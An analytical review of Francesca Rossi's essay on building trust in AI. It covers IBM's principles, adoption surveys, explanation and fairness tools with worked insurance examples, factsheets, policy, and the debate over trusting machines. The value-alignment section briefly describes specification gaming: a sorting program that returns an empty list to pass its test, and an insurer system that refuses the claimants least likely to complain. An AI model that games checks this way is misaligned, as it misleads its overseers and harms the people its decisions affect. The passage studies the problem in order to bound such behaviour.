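# Francesca Rossi's essay "Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence"

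## The essay, its author and IBM's principles

*Building Trust In Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is an eight-page essay by the computer scientist Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Rossi argues that people and organisations will not make full use of AI unless they can trust both the technology and the companies that produce it. By 2018 companies, researchers and public bodies had published many ethical principles for AI, and Rossi thought it was time to turn them into working tools, disclosure and policy.

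The essay appears on pages 127 to 134 of volume 72, number 1 of the *Journal of International Affairs*, which students run at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs. The printed issue is dated 2018, and the journal put the text online on 6 February 2019. The issue's theme was the "fourth industrial revolution", a term people use for the economic change they expect from automation and digital technology. Judging by the contents list in the journal's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, most of the other contributors wrote about work and development, including gig contracts, gender, manufacturing in Africa and farm machinery factories in Argentina. Rossi also spoke at the launch on 4 February to students, professors and practitioners, according to Columbia SIPA's *Journal of International Affairs Celebrates Latest Issue*. She was addressing policy readers, which is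 partly why she starts by explaining what AI is and uses no mathematics. She reports no experiment of her own.

At the time of the essay, Rossi was AI Ethics Global Leader at IBM Research and a professor of computer science, on leave, at the University of Padova. She was also a member of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission had set up to write ethics guidelines and recommend policy. She had taught at Padova for 20 years, according to her IBM Research staff profile, and her research fields include constraint reasoning (finding solutions that satisfy stated conditions) and collective decision making. She joined IBM in 2015 and, as Fortune (2021) reported, began by gathering 40 colleagues, which led to an internal board overseeing the company's AI.

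She is now IBM's Global Leader for Responsible AI and AI Governance, an IBM Fellow and a co-chair of the company's Responsible Technology Board. Her views have changed little. In *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA* (Covato, 2026), an interview for the Italian outlet Formiche, she said that competitive advantage would come from building trustworthy systems rather than from having the most powerful models.

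The essay has six parts. Rossi explains what AI is, describes "a problem of trust", and lists seven sets of published principles. The longest part, on putting principles into practice, covers explainability, bias, and trust in the producers of AI. The next part is on policy, mostly about the European Union. In the conclusion, Rossi asks AI makers, AI users and policymakers to build a system of trust together.

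### The ideas Rossi relies on

Rossi divides AI research into two traditions. In one, people write rules and logical conditions, and the machine reasons from them. A bank's program might refuse any loan whose repayments exceed a third of the applicant's income, and anyone who reads that rule can see why an application failed. Rossi says this kind of AI always finds a correct solution if people specify the problem correctly. It works only where the designers can foresee every scenario.

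In the other tradition, the program learns patterns from examples. The bank would supply thousands of past loans, with a record of which borrowers repaid, and the program would adjust its internal numbers until its predictions fitted that record. This approach suits problems that nobody can state completely, such as recognising speech. It takes a lot of data, the results are usually harder to explain, and Rossi adds that there is "always a small margin of error". She gives no figure for this margin, which depends on the task and the data. She notes that researchers increasingly combine the two approaches.

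Learning from examples is the main source of what Rossi calls the black box, a system whose users cannot inspect how it gets from input to output. Deep learning, the most successful form of the data-driven approach, spreads a decision over so many internal numbers that even the engineers cannot simply read off a reason. A vendor may also keep its data and logic secret. Rossi's complaint that commercial systems give users little view of the "underlying data, processes, and logic" covers both problems. A company can end the secrecy by disclosing this information, but dealing with the complexity requires explainability, the ability to give people usable reasons for a system's output, which Rossi called an outstanding challenge in 2018.

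Rossi focuses mainly on enterprise AI, her term for systems that help professionals and organisations make decisions, as opposed to consumer services such as navigation or voice-controlled homes. A doctor, teacher or financial adviser receives a recommendation and then decides. The results often affect someone other than the user. A hospital may trust a program that its patients have never heard of, and Rossi does not always make clear whether she means the trust of adopters or that of the public.

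Rossi does not define trust either. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, and trustworthiness is whether the thing deserves that reliance. A doctor may trust a diagnostic program that is often wrong, or distrust one that is nearly always right. Rossi writes about trust almost throughout and mentions trustworthiness only twice, in a list of policy recommendations and in her last sentence. Yet her argument needs both ideas, because she expects trust to lead to adoption, while checking a system for bias bears on whether it deserves trust. A developer could pursue trust and neglect trustworthiness. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett and colleagues observe that computer scientists build AI in ways they hope will win trust, so that people will use it.

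### IBM's principles from 2017 to 2026

The first set of principles Rossi lists is from IBM, her employer. Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, presented the earliest version at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 17 January 2017, as SiliconANGLE reported in *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty lays out guidelines for ethical AI development* (2017). Its three headings were purpose, transparency and skills. The full wording is in IBM's *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*. IBM then preferred the word "cognitive" to "artificial intelligence".

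Under purpose, IBM committed to technology that augments human intelligence and predicted that its systems would not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency. Under transparency, it promised to make clear when and why it was applying AI, where the main data and expertise came from, and how it had trained its systems. It also stated there that clients own their business models and intellectual property. Under skills, it promised to help students and workers prepare for new kinds of jobs. Guru Banavar, IBM's chief science officer for cognitive computing, published a variant with "opportunity" as the third heading and much the same content. The January 2017 text does not mention bias or include a promise to explain individual decisions.

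Both had appeared about a year later. In *We need a new era of data responsibility*, an article for the Forum's annual meeting that looked back on the data breaches of 2017, Rometty asked whether unintended biases were built into AI systems. She also wrote that a company that cannot explain its algorithms' decisions should not have its products on the market. Rossi's description of deep learning, a few months later, suggests that much of the industry would have failed this test.

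IBM published its Principles for Trust and Transparency in May 2018, according to Miranda (2019) in *Trust and Responsibility. Earned and Practiced Daily*. This version was current when Rossi wrote her essay. The first principle is that "the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence". The second is that "data and insights belong to their creator". The third is that new technology, including AI systems, "must be transparent and explainable". Skills no longer had its own heading and moved under the first principle, where IBM combined training commitments with advice to governments, including its opposition to taxing automation. Data ownership, a single point under transparency in 2017, became a separate principle. The third principle now covered bias, which IBM admitted no company can ever fully eliminate.

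The "creator" in the second principle is in effect IBM's client, usually another organisation. IBM promises that clients own their data and any insights its systems draw from it. A hospital that runs patient records through IBM's software therefore keeps its rights to the records and the findings. The patients are covered by a separate passage on privacy, in which IBM undertakes to comply with the law of each country where it operates. The ownership promise costs IBM much less than it would cost a company that earns its money from advertising. IBM also used the principle to set out positions on trade and regulation, including that clients, not governments, should determine where data is stored.

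IBM later added a more technical layer of five "pillars" beneath the principles: explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. Robustness means that a system copes with abnormal inputs and deliberate attacks. The list also separated explainability from transparency, which the 2018 principles had joined. Explainability concerns how and why a system reached a particular conclusion, while transparency concerns what its makers disclose about its data, workings and limits. IBM matched each pillar with one of its own resources, such as the AI Fairness 360 toolkit for fairness.

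The wording in 2026 is different again. IBM now has "Principles of Trust", which apply to technology in general. Technology should augment human capabilities, rest on responsible data governance, and be open and transparent. The second principle no longer includes data ownership and instead covers responsible collection, sharing and use of data. The pillars are down to four because explanation is now part of transparency. Fairness now shares a pillar with "human value alignment", which means that a system's behaviour should fit the relevant human values. In 2026, IBM's website still carried an edition of the 2018 principles that kept data ownership and mentioned the newer product watsonx.

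### Rossi's summary against IBM's text

| Text | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, January 2017 | Purpose: augmenting human intelligence | Transparency | Skills |
| IBM, May 2018 | AI augments human intelligence | Data and insights belong to their creator | Technology must be transparent and explainable |
| Rossi, summary of IBM's principles | AI augments human intelligence and does not replace it | Trust is key to adoption | Data policies should be transparent |
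| Rossi, on IBM's software | Explainability | Fairness | Traceability |
| IBM, 2026 | Technology augments human capabilities | Responsible data governance | Open and transparent technology |

Only the first item of Rossi's summary matches the list IBM had published in May 2018. Her second, that trust is key to adoption, replaces IBM's principle on data ownership. It is a claim about how people behave and commits IBM to nothing. IBM's 2017 text had also said that people's confidence in cognitive systems was vital if these were to fulfil their potential, but it gave this as the reason for a commitment to transparency.

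Her third item is narrower than IBM's, because it asks for transparency only about data policies, while IBM had said that AI systems themselves must be transparent and explainable. Explainability is the first topic in her part on practice, but her summary of IBM's principles omits that the company had made it a requirement. She does not return to ownership in the same way. When she discusses data, she wants the people who provide it to know how companies handle, store and use it, and she points to the rights over personal data in European law. IBM's principle instead concerned what business clients own.

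The mismatch probably arises because Rossi's notes for this summary cite two IBM web pages, "Trusted AI For Business" and "Trusted AI", rather than the Principles for Trust and Transparency. IBM's own page for the Principles is the better source to quote for the company's commitments in 2018.

Rossi also writes that IBM's researchers had released "trust and transparency capabilities" designed around three core principles: explainability, fairness and traceability. These capabilities are software, but their name is almost the same as that of the company's own principles, so the two sets of three are easy to confuse. Traceability here means keeping a record of a system's accuracy, performance and fairness, so that a business can later account for its decisions.

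### The other six sets, and what the list is for

Besides IBM's, Rossi lists these:

- Google's principles of June 2018, which call for AI that benefits society, is safe and fair, respects privacy and stays accountable to people.
- The 23 Asilomar principles, drafted at a conference in 2017, which by Rossi's count 1,273 researchers and 2,541 other people had signed.
- The eight tenets of the Partnership on AI, a body for discussing good practice whose members must all sign them.
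- The principles and recommendations of AI4People, addressed to European policymakers.
- Five principles that she attributes to the World Economic Forum.
- The general principles of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which place AI within a human rights framework.

The attribution to the Forum is a mistake. Rossi's note cites Smith (2018), *5 core principles to keep AI ethical*, an article on the Forum's website, but Smith was reporting on a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament. The article ends with a disclaimer that its views are the author's alone. The same five principles appear in UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), where the committee suggested them as a basis for a code across all sectors. The error does not weaken Rossi's argument, because a parliamentary committee supports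 it at least as well as the Forum would.

Rossi lists the seven sets to show that the discussion of principles has already produced results, so that she can call them "an important first step" and move on to implementation. She does not compare them, rank them or ask where they conflict. She was also involved in the field she surveys. She had co-written the AI4People white paper, and IBM had co-founded the Partnership on AI in 2016.

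The implementation she then describes is largely IBM's. Rossi worked for IBM, which sold tools of the kind she recommends, and every tool she names came from the company, although it released at least one, AI Fairness 360, as free open-source software. Eight of her sixteen notes lead to IBM publications, as does her only survey evidence that businesses hesitate over AI. IBM had promoted that survey and the new bias tools in the same September 2018 announcement, which TweakTown ran as *IBM Takes Major Step in Breaking Open the Black Box of AI*. The journal printed Rossi's post at IBM beneath the essay, so she concealed nothing, and an employee of a software company may well be right about what software can do. But she mentions no competing tool and no independent test of IBM's, and her figures on why companies hold back come from a company that sells tools to address their concerns.

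## Rossi's argument and proposals

Rossi's argument starts from the benefits of AI and arrives at duties for companies and governments. Put in order, Rossi makes four claims:

1. AI will bring large benefits to science, wellbeing and the economy, and businesses get the best results when they combine it with human abilities.
2. People worry about AI. They want to know whether its decisions are fair and fit human values, whether anyone can explain them, what companies do with the data, and who is responsible when something goes wrong.
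3. Without answers, many people will not trust AI, so they will neither fully adopt it nor get its benefits.
4. Companies should therefore answer these worries through their products and through disclosure, and policymakers should help them.

Few readers would dispute that AI has benefits or that people worry about it. Rossi's proposals depend heavily on her prediction that unanswered worries will hold back adoption. She mostly argues from this effect on adoption, but there are other reasons to want fair systems. A wrongly refused insurance claim, for example, harms the customer whether or not it slows sales of AI.

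She made the same prediction about adoption in an interview with ACM (2019), the international society for computing. In the white paper *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) also treat the underuse of AI as a harm in its own right. They fear that misplaced concerns or clumsy regulation could lead a society to give up AI's benefits, and they compare this with the public backlash against genetically modified crops.

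### The survey behind the argument

Rossi's figures on adoption come from a 2018 survey by IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics. The survey covered 5,001 executives in 18 industries, including leaders of government agencies and educational institutions. Rossi reports that 82% of enterprises were considering AI or moving ahead with it, that 60% of those companies feared liability issues, and that 63% said they lacked the skills to use AI well.

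The survey report, IBM Institute for Business Value's *Shifting toward Enterprise-grade AI*, is more cautious than Rossi's essay. Its 82% are companies "at least considering" adoption, including some that had done nothing yet. Rossi also gives 93% for "high-performing" enterprises, but these had rated themselves as ahead of their peers. The 63% is the share of all respondents who named the availability of skilled people as a barrier.

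The 60% figure differs most from its source. In the survey report, it is the share of executives who named "regulatory constraints" as a barrier. Rossi repeats the phrase about fearing liability from IBM's press release, which MC Press Online carried. Regulatory constraints and fear of liability overlap, since a company may worry about fines under a new law. But a hospital that cannot lawfully send patient records abroad faces a regulatory constraint even if it does not fear being sued.

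After skills and regulation, the other seven barriers in the report were legal, security and privacy concerns about data (55%), organisational readiness (44%), data governance (43%), availability of data (43%), availability of technology (29%), executive support (27%) and customer readiness (22%). The results support Rossi on data handling. Regulatory constraints had also risen from 29% in 2016, and the European Union's data protection law took effect in the year of the second survey. The survey does not test her wider claim about trust, because none of the nine barriers is trust, bias or a lack of explanations. Customer readiness, the item closest to public acceptance, came last and had fallen from 28%.

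Later IBM surveys addressed the question more directly. According to IBM's *Data Suggests Growth in Enterprise Adoption of AI* (2024), the main barriers to deployment were limited skills (33%), complex data (25%) and ethical concerns (23%). In the same research, 57% of IT staff at organisations not exploring or using generative AI cited data privacy and 43% cited trust and transparency, as reported in TechRepublic's *IBM: While Enterprise Adoption of AI Increases, Barriers are Limiting Its Usage*. These stated reasons for holding back may not predict what respondents would do if they had better tools.

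### Explaining one decision

For the black box problem, Rossi points to OpenScale, a commercial IBM product. IBM's *New open and scalable platform makes it easy to use AI* (2018) announced it in October 2018 as a way to manage AI systems built by any company. Software that has to work with other companies' models cannot depend on reading their internal numbers, so it changes the inputs and records what happens to the outputs.

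Suppose an insurer's model rejects a claim for $9,000. The customer made it ten days after the policy began and has never claimed before. Following the method in IBM's *Explaining transactions*, part of the product's documentation, the explanation takes five steps:

1. An employee selects the rejected claim from a list of recent decisions.
2. The software creates about 5,000 slightly altered copies of the claim. One might be for $8,500, and another might date from the policy's fourteenth day.
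3. It runs the copies through the insurer's model and records each answer.
4. It fits a simple formula to these answers, with a weight for each feature of the claim. This technique is called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations".
5. It shows the weights as percentages. The timing might have a weight of 50%, the amount 30%, and the clean record minus 20%, where the minus sign means that the record counted towards approval.

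The software can also produce a contrastive explanation, which gives the smallest changes that would reverse the decision and the largest that would leave it unchanged. The employee might learn that the model would have approved the same claim on day 40. For models with two possible outcomes, the employee can enter other values and rerun the analysis.

These explanations are more useful to the insurer than a bare rejection, but they have limits. The formula approximates the model only for claims similar to the one being explained, and the approximation can be poor. IBM writes that "in an ideal setting" features with high weights matter most. The display can also confuse people, because a high "importance" score in a contrastive explanation marks a feature to which the model is *least* sensitive, almost the opposite of what the word means in LIME. Finally, the model's reason may be bad even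 when the explanation is accurate. Early claims may be a real sign of fraud, or the model may have learned an old prejudice of the company's investigators, and the percentages look the same in both cases.

IBM has kept the approach. Its *Explaining model transactions*, updated in December 2024, adds a method called SHAP, which calculates how much each feature changes the result on average, over all possible combinations of the other features. Rossi cites no experiments that test whether such explanations help people make better decisions.

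### Finding and reducing bias

Rossi's main tool against bias is IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey et al., 2018) describes 71 metrics and nine methods of mitigating bias. Some change the training data, some change how the model learns, and others adjust the model's decisions after it makes them.

Rossi illustrates the use of such tools with an insurance company that checks its fraud detection system for unintended bias. The company could compare actual approval rates with normal ones, identify any bias and see which factors led to a refusal. She gives no numbers, so suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims from each of two groups of customers, and 800 claims in group A and 600 in group B are valid. The system approves 800 claims in group A, of which 760 are valid, and 600 in group B, of which 570 are.

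Four of the toolkit's metrics give these results:

| Fairness metric | What it compares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Ratio of approval rates | 60% ÷ 80% | 0.75 |
| Statistical parity difference | Gap in approval rates | 60% − 80% | −20 points |
| Equal opportunity difference | Gap in approval of valid claims | 95% − 95% | 0 |
| Average odds difference | Average of the gaps for valid and invalid claims | (0 − 12.5 points) ÷ 2 | −6.25 points |

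A common rule of thumb treats a disparate impact below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, and the system fails that test. It is fair by the equal opportunity measure, however, because a customer with a valid claim has a 95% chance of approval in either group. The average odds difference also takes invalid claims into account. The system wrongly approves 40 of the 200 invalid claims in group A (20%) but only 30 of the 400 in group B (7.5%), so its mistakes favour dishonest or mistaken customers in group A.

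The insurer cannot choose a metric by arithmetic alone. Bellamy and colleagues write that no single metric is best in all contexts, and they cite a proof that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Rossi agrees that developers must choose the notion of fairness that suits the application, but she does not say who should decide if the insurer, its customers and a regulator disagree. When IBM's designers tested an early version of the toolkit's website, even users familiar with AI found the choice of datasets, groups and metrics overwhelming.

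If the insurer decides to act, one of the simplest methods is reweighing. It leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more when the model learns. The weight is

P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group, label)

where P is a share of all the claims and the label is "valid" or "invalid". The top of the fraction is the share that a type of claim would have if group and validity were unrelated, and the bottom is the share it actually has. Half of the claims come from group A, 70% of all claims are valid, and valid claims from group A make up 40% of the total. Their weight is therefore 0.5 × 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or 0.875.

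| Type of claim | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, group A | 800 | 0.875 | 700 |
| Invalid, group A | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Valid, group B | 600 | 1.167 | 700 |
| Invalid, group B | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |

In the weighted data, 70% of the claims in each group are valid, so a model trained on it is less likely to treat membership of group B as a sign of fraud. This does not guarantee equal approval rates, because other features, such as the customer's address, may still differ between the groups.

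Whether reweighing makes the system fairer depends on why past investigators marked fewer of group B's claims as valid. They may have wrongly marked honest claims as invalid, in which case the weights partly correct an injustice, and the reassuring 95% was misleading because it was measured against those labels. But if the labels are right, equal approval rates require wrong decisions. To approve 700 claims in each group, the insurer would have to refuse at least 100 valid claims from group A and pay at least 100 invalid ones from group B.

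Bellamy and colleagues tested the mitigation methods on public datasets about income, credit and reoffending, with 25 random splits of each. On the income data, reweighing improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. The gains were smallest on the credit data, which had only 1,000 records, and more mixed on the reoffending data. Another method, which favors the disadvantaged group in close cases, improved fairness considerably but greatly reduced accuracy.

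Rossi also describes IBM's commercial monitoring service, which recommends data to add when it detects bias. More data helps if the insurer had too few examples from group B for the model to learn from, but it would not remove a real difference between the groups in the share of valid claims.

### What a factsheet records

Explanations and bias checks concern the technology, but Rossi also wants people to be able to trust the companies that make it. She asks companies to be open about their design choices, use of data and methods for dealing with bias, mainly through AI factsheets.

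Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, modelled the idea on the declarations in which manufacturers state that a product meets a standard. A factsheet covers five areas:

- **Purpose:** what the service is for, and what people should not use it for.
- **Basic performance:** how accurate it is, with separate results for groups such as men and women or different ages.
- **Safety:** checks for bias, whether anyone can explain the outputs, and how well the service copes when new data differ from the training data.
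- **Security:** how it stands up to deliberate attacks.
- **Lineage:** which data and model versions the supplier used, and when it retrained them.

The supplier can add test results later but cannot remove old ones, and every change to the service requires a new version of the factsheet. An auditor could then find out which model was used to refuse a claim two years earlier. A supplier may keep the details of its algorithm secret for competitive reasons, but should at least name its type and provide sample outputs with explanations.

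Arnold and colleagues give an economic reason for this work. Businesses that buy AI often lack the expertise to tell a well-tested service from a poor one, so they have little reason to pay extra for quality they cannot see, and careful suppliers lose out. Factsheets would let buyers compare services. Of IBM's proposals, this one comes closest to connecting trust with trustworthiness, because a buyer's confidence would depend on test results.

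It would also depend on who ran the tests. Arnold and colleagues wanted factsheets to be voluntary at first, with suppliers testing their own services. They saw that a supplier might choose conditions that made its service look good, so they called for standard metrics and tests, most of which did not exist yet. The insurer in the example could truthfully report that it approves 95% of valid claims in both groups and leave out the ratio of 0.75. Arnold and colleagues also warned against applying the 0.8 threshold without regard to context. They expected independent certification only later, and probably only where the stakes were very high.

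### Policy and accountability

Rossi does not think companies can do this alone. She wants "strong collaboration" with policymakers and regulators, using standards, guidelines, good practice and financial incentives alongside what she calls hard laws. She also wants both the producers and users of AI to have a say. She does not specify which duties should be legally binding. This omission is important because the executives in IBM's survey had named regulation as a barrier, and clear rules might either reassure their companies or give them another reason to wait.

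Her concrete proposals come from the AI4People paper, which makes 20 recommendations. Rossi picks out the following:

- assessing what AI systems, and the institutions that use them, are capable of
- requiring explanations and transparency, possibly with audits
- setting up processes for redress or compensation
- developing metrics for the trustworthiness of AI
- creating an EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI in order to protect public welfare
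- paying for ethical AI and for work across disciplines
- teaching the social and legal effects of AI.

These go well beyond IBM's tools. OpenScale can show an insurer why the model refused a customer's claim, but the customer also needs someone who can reverse the refusal. Floridi and colleagues connect this to trust, arguing that the public will accept AI only if people see its benefits as meaningful and believe its risks can be prevented, reduced or at least covered by insurance or redress.

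Rossi's proposals on accountability also consist mostly of redress and record-keeping. She names responsibility for bad outcomes as one of the public's worries. Factsheets would help establish what happened, but they would not settle who pays. If a hospital follows a faulty recommendation, the software company, the hospital and the doctor may blame one another, and the essay does not propose how to divide liability among them. This gap is noticeable because fear of liability is one of the two obstacles for which she gives a figure.

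She also mentions IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, a booklet for designers and developers. A later edition (2022) tells teams to keep detailed records of their decisions and to understand where the company's responsibility ends. It also says that everyone who helps create an AI system is accountable for considering its effects. That may encourage good habits, but a customer with a complaint would still need to know whom to contact.

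### Value alignment

Rossi lists alignment with human values among her opening concerns, along with fairness and explainability. She gives fairness and explainability each a heading and a software tool, but gives value alignment neither. The closest thing to practical help on value alignment is in the booklet. An earlier IBM version had it as one of five focal areas, and the 2022 edition advises teams to study their users' values and discuss which group's values the system expresses. For example, a team building a hotel's voice assistant should consult linguists about local languages and customs.

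Rossi was leading research on value alignment at IBM, so the omission was not for lack of interest. In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) explain that a system free to find its own route to a goal may find one that people consider unacceptable. They mention a program for sorting lists that always returned an empty list, because the test counted an empty list as sorted. An insurer's system that aimed only to reduce payments might learn to refuse the customers least likely to complain. Rossi and Mattei wanted to set ethical boundaries within which a system could pursue its goal.

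They describe two ways of doing this. One uses explicit rules in the form of CP-nets, which are sets of conditional preferences such as "if the car is a convertible, I prefer red". One CP-net represents what the user wants and another represents the ethical priorities. The system measures the distance between them. If the distance is below a set threshold, the system follows the user's preferences. Otherwise, it works down the user's ranking of the options until it finds one that is close enough to the ethical priorities.

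In the other method, the system learns the boundaries from examples. For example, a parent who sets up a film service marks some films as suitable for the children and others as unsuitable. The system learns one policy from these examples and another from viewers' ratings. The designer sets how much weight each policy has, and can make the system follow only the parent's examples, only the ratings, or a mix of the two.

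So for Rossi at that time, value alignment meant limits on what a system may do in a particular task. The research was at an early stage, and Rossi and Mattei did not know how to combine written rules with learned goals in general, or how to be sure that a system made of ethically bounded parts would stay within bounds. They also had not settled who should choose the boundaries, given that values differ between cultures and change over time. The parent chooses them for the film service, but a system for insurance claims affects people who have no access to its settings.

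## Whether AI should be trusted, and whether use depends on trust

Rossi assumes that trust in AI is worth having. Some philosophers and computer scientists disagree, arguing that people can trust one another but not machines, and that asking people to trust a machine lets its makers escape responsibility.

### The case against trusting AI

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *AI & Global Governance* in November 2018, three months before Rossi's essay appeared online, that nobody can really trust software. Bryson (2018) defines trust as a relationship between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do, and she argues that software is not our peer. She also makes the more practical claim that nobody should need to trust it, because engineers can measure how likely a system is to do its task and can build it so that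 investigators can establish who is responsible for any damage.

Bryson argues that AI's complexity does not prevent people from holding its developers to account. Societies have kept banks and governments accountable through records and logs for centuries, she says, although the brains of the people who run them are harder to inspect than any software. After every death involving a driverless car, she writes, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived, how it had interpreted this and why it had acted as it did. She wants similar standards for other software. Developers would record who wrote which code, when and why, document their tests, and monitor the system in use. They would be liable for any damage it caused unless they could prove they had done this. She also opposes making AI systems legal persons, because companies could then use them to avoid liability, as they do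 with shell companies.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches a similar conclusion by separating trust from reliance. We are disappointed when something we rely on fails, but we may feel betrayed by someone we trusted, because we expected that person to act out of goodwill or duty. In one of Ryan's examples, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties, so they can rely on him but have no reason to trust him. AI can be competent, and people can be vulnerable to its mistakes, but it has no goodwill and cannot take responsibility. Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but not trust it, and that calling it trustworthy draws attention away from the people who develop and use it.

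Both authors were criticising the general idea of trust in AI, not Rossi's essay. Ryan mainly criticised the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines, which called for trust in the technology itself as well as in the organisations behind it. Rossi was a member of that group, so his criticism at least applies to a position close to hers.

Most of Rossi's proposals would still hold if she accepted Bryson's objection to trusting AI. She could replace "trust" with "reliance" almost throughout without changing the bias checks, explanations or factsheets. The factsheets are close to the logs Bryson wants. The main difference is that Bryson backs the records with legal liability, while Rossi leaves open who should be liable.

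Bryson's argument also has a gap. A patient cannot read the logs of a diagnostic program or judge whether its test results apply to someone of her age and medical history. She has to depend on the hospital, the manufacturer and perhaps an auditor, and Ryan explicitly accepts that we can trust people and organisations. So she still needs to trust the program's makers and users, if not the program itself, and Rossi asks for trust in the makers too.

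Other philosophers want to keep using the word "trust" for machines. *Keep Trusting* proposes treating trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a common core. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* defines trust as a property that reliance can have in degrees. Trust is high when the user spends little effort on monitoring the system or is very confident that it is reliable. Trust in this sense saves effort if the system is good, but it is dangerous if the system is bad.

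### Warranted trust

The essay concentrates on too little trust in AI, but Rossi had already spoken of trust as something people can have too much of. On 16 May 2018 she chaired a session at a United Nations summit in Geneva about systems that should generate "the correct level of trust" in their users, according to the live captions in ITU's *Building Trust for Beneficial AI* (2018). The first speaker, Jess Whittlestone of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, warned that either too little or too much trust in AI could lead policy to go wrong.

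Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give a definition of the correct level. They start from a "contract", meaning a particular thing that the user expects of the system, such as accurate diagnoses or equal treatment of men and women. The rest follows in three steps:

1. A system is trustworthy for a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
2. A person trusts the system if she believes this and accepts the risk of being wrong. If she has nothing to lose, there is no trust.
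3. Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Changing how well the system can keep the contract would then change how much she trusts it.

Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic program because its screens look professional. Her trust is unwarranted even if the program is excellent, because she would trust a bad program with the same screens. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface made doctors more confident in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

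The definition also suggests an experiment. Suppose doctors in a simulation follow a program's advice in 80% of cases when the program is right 90% of the time. Researchers then secretly lower its accuracy to 60%. If the doctors still follow 80% of its advice after using the weakened program for a while, their trust had little to do with its ability. If they follow only 50%, much of their trust was warranted.

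This account answers much of the first objection because it makes trust depend on what the system can do. It also sets a stricter aim for explainability than Rossi's. According to Jacovi and colleagues, explanations should increase people's trust in a trustworthy system and their distrust of an untrustworthy one. A company selling software has an obvious reason to prefer explanations that increase trust.

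By 2026 Rossi was more openly worried about excessive trust. In the October interview with Covato, she again linked trustworthy systems to competitive advantage and named several risks that governments, companies and citizens tend to underestimate. She said perhaps the most underrated is that relying on machines too much or too uncritically can weaken our ability to judge, learn and decide, and that people could end up with tools that think in their place. This concern is hard to reconcile with an argument that values trust mainly because it leads to adoption, since adoption includes uncritical use.

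### Whether distrust holds back use

The most useful evidence on Rossi's prediction comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, with about 1,000 in each. A University of Melbourne team ran the survey independently between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, and the professional services firm KPMG helped to fund it. The samples matched national populations by age, gender and region, although Gillespie and colleagues note that people over 65 were slightly under-represented in eight countries.

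In the survey, 66% of respondents said they "intentionally use AI tools" at least every few months, including 38% who did so weekly or daily. Only 46% were willing to trust AI, while 19% were neutral and 35% were unwilling. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have used AI without being willing to trust it.

These two questions did not always concern the same technology. For the question on trust, the researchers randomly assigned each person one of four topics: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, or AI in general. Someone who uses a chatbot every week may have said, without contradicting herself, that she distrusts hiring software. But even among people asked about generative AI, only 44% were willing to trust it.

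The team had asked some of the same questions in 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT:

| Share of respondents in 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work, even rarely | 54% | 67% |
| Employees who say their organisation uses AI | 34% | 71% |

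Trust in AI fell while its use rose, the opposite of what Rossi's argument implies. Falling trust did not stop AI from spreading, although use might have risen even faster if people had trusted it more. The two surveys also questioned different people.

In the 2024 survey, people who trusted AI more used it more often. The correlation was 0.48, so differences in trust account for about 23% of the variation in use. Gillespie and colleagues caution that such figures do not establish causes. Trust may lead people to use AI, or people may come to trust it because they have found it useful.

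People's reasons for not using AI are more direct evidence. Among the 27% of employees who never intentionally used it at work, 58% said it was not helpful, required or used for their job, and only 12% said they did not trust it. In some rich countries, including the United States and Australia, 15–20% gave distrust as a reason. When the researchers compared several predictors of use at work, trust had a very small effect (0.05) and knowledge of AI a much larger one (0.46). Trust had a stronger, negative effect on how critically employees treated AI (−0.24), meaning that those who trusted it more checked it less.

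Trust was more strongly correlated with accepting the use of AI in society (0.70). Acceptance could still affect adoption, because voters who do not accept a technology may support restrictions on it. The results also fit Rossi's view of how to earn trust. The strongest predictor of trust was confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI, combined with a belief that current laws make it safe. Four in five people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system with safeguards such as human oversight, monitoring or independent checks. However, this is easy to say in a survey, and few respondents would know whether a given check was any good.

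### Casual use and high stakes

Most of the use in these figures is casual. A person who asks a chatbot to draft an email can read the result and throw it away, so she needs hardly any trust. A hospital takes a much greater risk when it lets software decide which scans a doctor looks at first. Rossi was writing mainly about enterprise AI, where decisions like the hospital's are common, and her claim is more plausible there.

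The Melbourne survey supports this to some extent. When employees chose the best balance between people and AI in management decisions such as hiring, promotion and pay, 45% preferred that people keep 75% of the control, and another 14% wanted no AI. Only 12% wanted AI to have most or all of the control. People were more willing to trust AI in healthcare (52%) than elsewhere, but they had read a description in which doctors used it to inform their decisions, so their answers may reflect trust in doctors.

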